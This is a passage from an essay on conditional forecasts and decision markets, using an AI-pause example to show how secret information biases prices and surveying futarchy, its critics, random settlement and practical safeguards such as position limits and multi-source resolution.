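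Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, and offer two remedies:

- **Pay for the result the ministry wants, plus a small bonus for accuracy.** Say the forecaster gets $1 if the chosen project succeeds and up to 20 cents for accuracy. Honesty is then worth about 65 cents on average and the false forecast about 41 cents. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference between the projects' chances of success, so the ministry must have some idea of that difference.
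- **Score only the forecaster's error, and not the uncertainty of the event.** This requires repeated events. Suppose a forecaster gives similar hospitals a 30% chance of an attack, and attackers hit 20 out of 50. The squared gap between 40% and 30% is 0.010. Subtracting an allowance for luck, 0.4 × 0.6 / 49, leaves an error of about 0.005. Steering towards a predictable event no longer helps, but the method cannot score a one-off event such as the arrival of AGI.

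### When a good policy looks harmful

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead readers who take it as a measure of the action's effect. For example, a government might run secret safety tests on AI systems and pause development only when the results look bad, which they do 30% of the time. The table gives the risk of a disaster.

| | Tests look bad (30% of cases) | Tests look good (70% of cases) | Average over all cases |
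|---|---|---|---|
| With a pause | 30% | 4% | 11.8% |
| Without a pause | 50% | 5% | 18.5% |

A pause reduces the risk in both columns. But traders who cannot see the tests know that the government pauses only in the bad cases, so a contract on disaster given a pause trades at 30 cents, and one on disaster given no pause trades at 5 cents. A politician could cite these prices to argue that pausing makes a disaster six times as likely.

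Both prices are perfectly calibrated, since disaster would follow 30% of pauses and 5% of decisions not to pause. Scoring the forecasts afterwards would therefore never reveal the mistake. If the legislature believed the politician and banned pauses, the overall risk of disaster would rise from 12.5% under the government's policy to 18.5%.

The blogger Dynomight gave a real example in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. In 2022, prices on Manifold implied an 18% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. The danger of the zone itself probably explained some of the gap. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks.

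This problem also affects the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, which assumes no substantial slowdown. If governments slow AI down mainly when progress frightens them, a year without a slowdown is more likely to be one of unremarkable progress. The milestone could then be less likely given no slowdown than it would be if governments had decided in advance never to intervene.

### Decision markets and their critics

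Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations should use conditional prices to make decisions. In a decision market, traders bet on an outcome separately for each option. For example, they might bet on a company's share price if it dismisses its chief executive, and on the price if it keeps her. Once the company decides, bets that assumed the other choice are cancelled and refunded. Hanson's other examples, in notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), include choosing which aid projects to fund. Futarchy, his proposal for government, would let voters choose the goals and let markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them.

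Hanson knew about the problem with secret information by 2002, when he listed "decision selection bias" among the potential difficulties in a set of slides called *Conditional Markets*. Critics think it is far more serious than he does. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, uses the example of an election to argue that futarchy could lead a society to the wrong choice.

Ten years later, Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that putting the market in charge does not solve the problem. In the main example, a market chooses which of two coins to flip, and a contract on the chosen coin pays $1 if it lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads.

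Traders will still pay more for coin B if they expect to learn which way it always lands before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A, and holders of B get their money back. If it always lands heads, they win $1. Because their bet counts only if the coin always lands heads, B is worth much more to them than 59 cents.

A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran this market and announced the truth about coin B a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a post from the site's newsletter, reports that traders had pushed B to about 90%. It calls the set-up artificial, because real policies seldom have exactly known odds or a scheduled revelation. It also describes a second experiment, in which Manifold traders used decision markets to choose their moves at rock-paper-scissors and beat a single opponent four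 games to three, though a team choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that the price of coin B was badly biased. He argued that the bias appears only when traders set a price, somebody then learns something new, and the decision follows. He thinks organisers can avoid that order by letting people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market, and by announcing exactly when the decision will happen. If the timing is uncertain, they can run a new market just before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

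In the pause example, this means publishing the test results before trading starts. After bad results, the contracts should trade at about 30 cents with a pause and 50 cents without one, which is the right comparison. But a government may have good reason to keep the results secret, for example if a test revealed how to build a weapon. Letting officials trade on the secret results instead would conflict with proposals in Congress to keep officials out of these markets.

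Publishing the results can also make prices less reliable. If everyone expects a pause after bad results, traders have little reason to price the contract without a pause carefully, because it will almost certainly be cancelled. A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that this does less harm than it seems. If a bad option's price came close to winning, traders would see that its contract might not be cancelled and would correct the price. The market might therefore still rank the best option first, even if it misjudged how much better that option was.

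*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a decision market can mislead even without secret information, because the decision itself tells traders what other traders think. Suppose a market is deciding on a bailout. Traders may reason that the market would approve one only if many people expected a crisis, so they bet on hard times after a bailout even if it would help. A market on pausing AI could reject a useful pause for the same reason. The effect is strongest when each trader knows little, which is also when a market is most useful.

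The post has only circumstantial evidence for this. Ford once ran internal prediction markets on whether customers would like certain car features, and the prices of the cheaper contracts were far too optimistic. The post attributes this to traders assuming any feature Ford tested must have some merit. But Ford may have cancelled some of those contracts, which would explain the optimism just as well.

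Hanson thinks large distortions are uncommon. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he constructed a case in which the prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss. He then varied the relationship between the two possible share prices, one if the executive stays and one if the executive leaves, and found few other cases like it. That is reassuring for companies, but government decisions about AI risk are closer to his worst case because a few people make them with secret information, while traders know little.

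### Random decisions

The most reliable way to measure what an action does is to decide at random whether to take it, as in a medical trial. Dynomight suggested doing this for some decisions that people bet on, by rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision.

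In the pause example, the bets would then count only when the decision did not depend on the secret tests. The contracts would trade at 11.8 cents with a pause and 18.5 without, correctly showing that pausing helps. The overall risk would rise only slightly, from 12.5% to about 12.6%. But the government would have to promise that, even when the tests looked bad, it would accept a 1-in-40 chance of being barred from pausing by the result of the die and coin, and it is hard to imagine any government keeping that promise.

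In Hanson's less disruptive version, an organisation would randomly reject about 5% of the changes it had decided to make and would never make a change at random. Whether this works depends on the wording of the contract. If the government cancelled 5% of its pauses, an ordinary contract on disaster without a pause would rise only from 5 cents to about 5.9, because nearly all the cases without a pause would still be the safe ones. A contract that counted only the randomly cancelled pauses would trade at 50 cents, against 30 for a pause, and the difference is exactly the effect of pausing when the tests look bad. A commenter on Hanson's post also pointed out that the wording matters.

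Random settlement could also make manipulation cheap. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of two firms competing for a government contract. A coin flip picks the winner 1% of the time, and the markets settle only in those cases. Otherwise, officials choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. A firm that props up its own price wins the contract in 79% of cases and risks its stake in only 0.5%, so it could stake up to about 158 times the contract's value before it would lose money on average. Honest traders who bet against it would also have their bets settled only 0.5% of the time, so few would bother. The calculation assumes that officials follow the price fairly mechanically. The firm gains much less if they treat the price as one piece of evidence among several.

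Sometimes a decision comes down to chance without anyone planning it. Hanson has suggested contracts on elections that count only if the vote is almost tied, when the winner is close to random. A similar contract could cover a Senate vote on an AI pause. It would rarely count, and a narrow result can have effects of its own, such as a legal challenge or a quick repeal.

Dynomight thinks conditional markets have some value, but recommends treating their prices like observational statistics, such as the finding that people with high vitamin D levels live longer. That seems right for AI policy. A price can prompt officials to ask why disaster looks more likely after a pause, but it should not settle whether to pause.

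### Practical measures

Organisers can also protect forecasts in simpler ways. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from markets on other subjects.

Position limits, which cap how much one person can bet, make a thin market harder to distort. Suppose a hundred traders have $100 each and correctly value a contract at 50 cents, while one trader with $10,000 values it at 90. The price would be 70 cents under the formula that Bridget Smart and colleagues derived. If a limit held the rich trader to $500, the price would be about 52. But limits also restrain people who correct false prices. Sempere (2020), in *Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems*, noted that PredictIt's fees and caps made its wrong prices not worth correcting. At PredictIt's later limit of $3,500, a trader who bet the maximum against a 55-cent contract worth 50 would gain about $390 on average,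 before fees. Limits therefore suit small markets better than large ones, and they work only where the site checks identities.

Longer settlement windows have the most direct evidence of protecting against manipulation. Suspicious trading in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract largely disappeared after the site began settling it on a 60-second average. For a contract on the best AI model, a median score over the last 30 days would protect better than an average, because a false score lasting less than half the month would have little or no effect on the median. But the contract would no longer forecast who leads at the end of the year.

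Settling a question from several sources protects it against one faulty or rigged ranking. If each of three rankings has a 5% chance of naming the wrong leader, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But the errors may not be independent. Meta submitted a specially tuned model to one ranking in 2025, and a company could submit the same tuned model to all three. Rankings also measure different things, so organisers need a rule for cases in which all three disagree, or there will be more disputes about how questions resolve.

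Withholding a forecast prevents people from reacting to it, but this can improve accuracy less than it seems. In the power-grid example, where warnings prompt people to prepare, a forecast of 60% is correct if kept secret, and one of 40% is correct if published. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.24, but secrecy leaves the blackout risk 20 percentage points higher. Secrecy is therefore a poor choice for warnings. A short delay does less harm, although a market cannot delay its own prices, and anyone who sees the forecast early can trade on it elsewhere.

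Another way to avoid the reaction is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who kept to horizons so short that new public health measures would hardly affect the results. The same approach works for next month's AI benchmark scores, because companies can't do much to change them in a few weeks. But such short-range forecasts are little help in predicting the 2030s.

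Stating which policy a forecast assumes is the easiest measure and suits AI timelines best. It lets readers see whether two forecasters disagree about technology or about government policy. However, journalists may leave out the condition, and forecasts can't be scored if their condition isn't met. If governments pause AI in one case out of ten, a platform needs ten times as many questions to test its forecasts of what happens after a pause.

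Forecasters can reduce both problems by publishing three numbers: the chance of AGI by 2030 if governments do not restrict AI training, the chance if they do, and the chance of restrictions. Together these give an overall forecast that journalists can quote without a condition and that can be scored whatever governments do. Readers who think restrictions are more likely can substitute their own estimate. Forecasters should also say whether they mean restrictions imposed for any reason or only those prompted by alarming progress.
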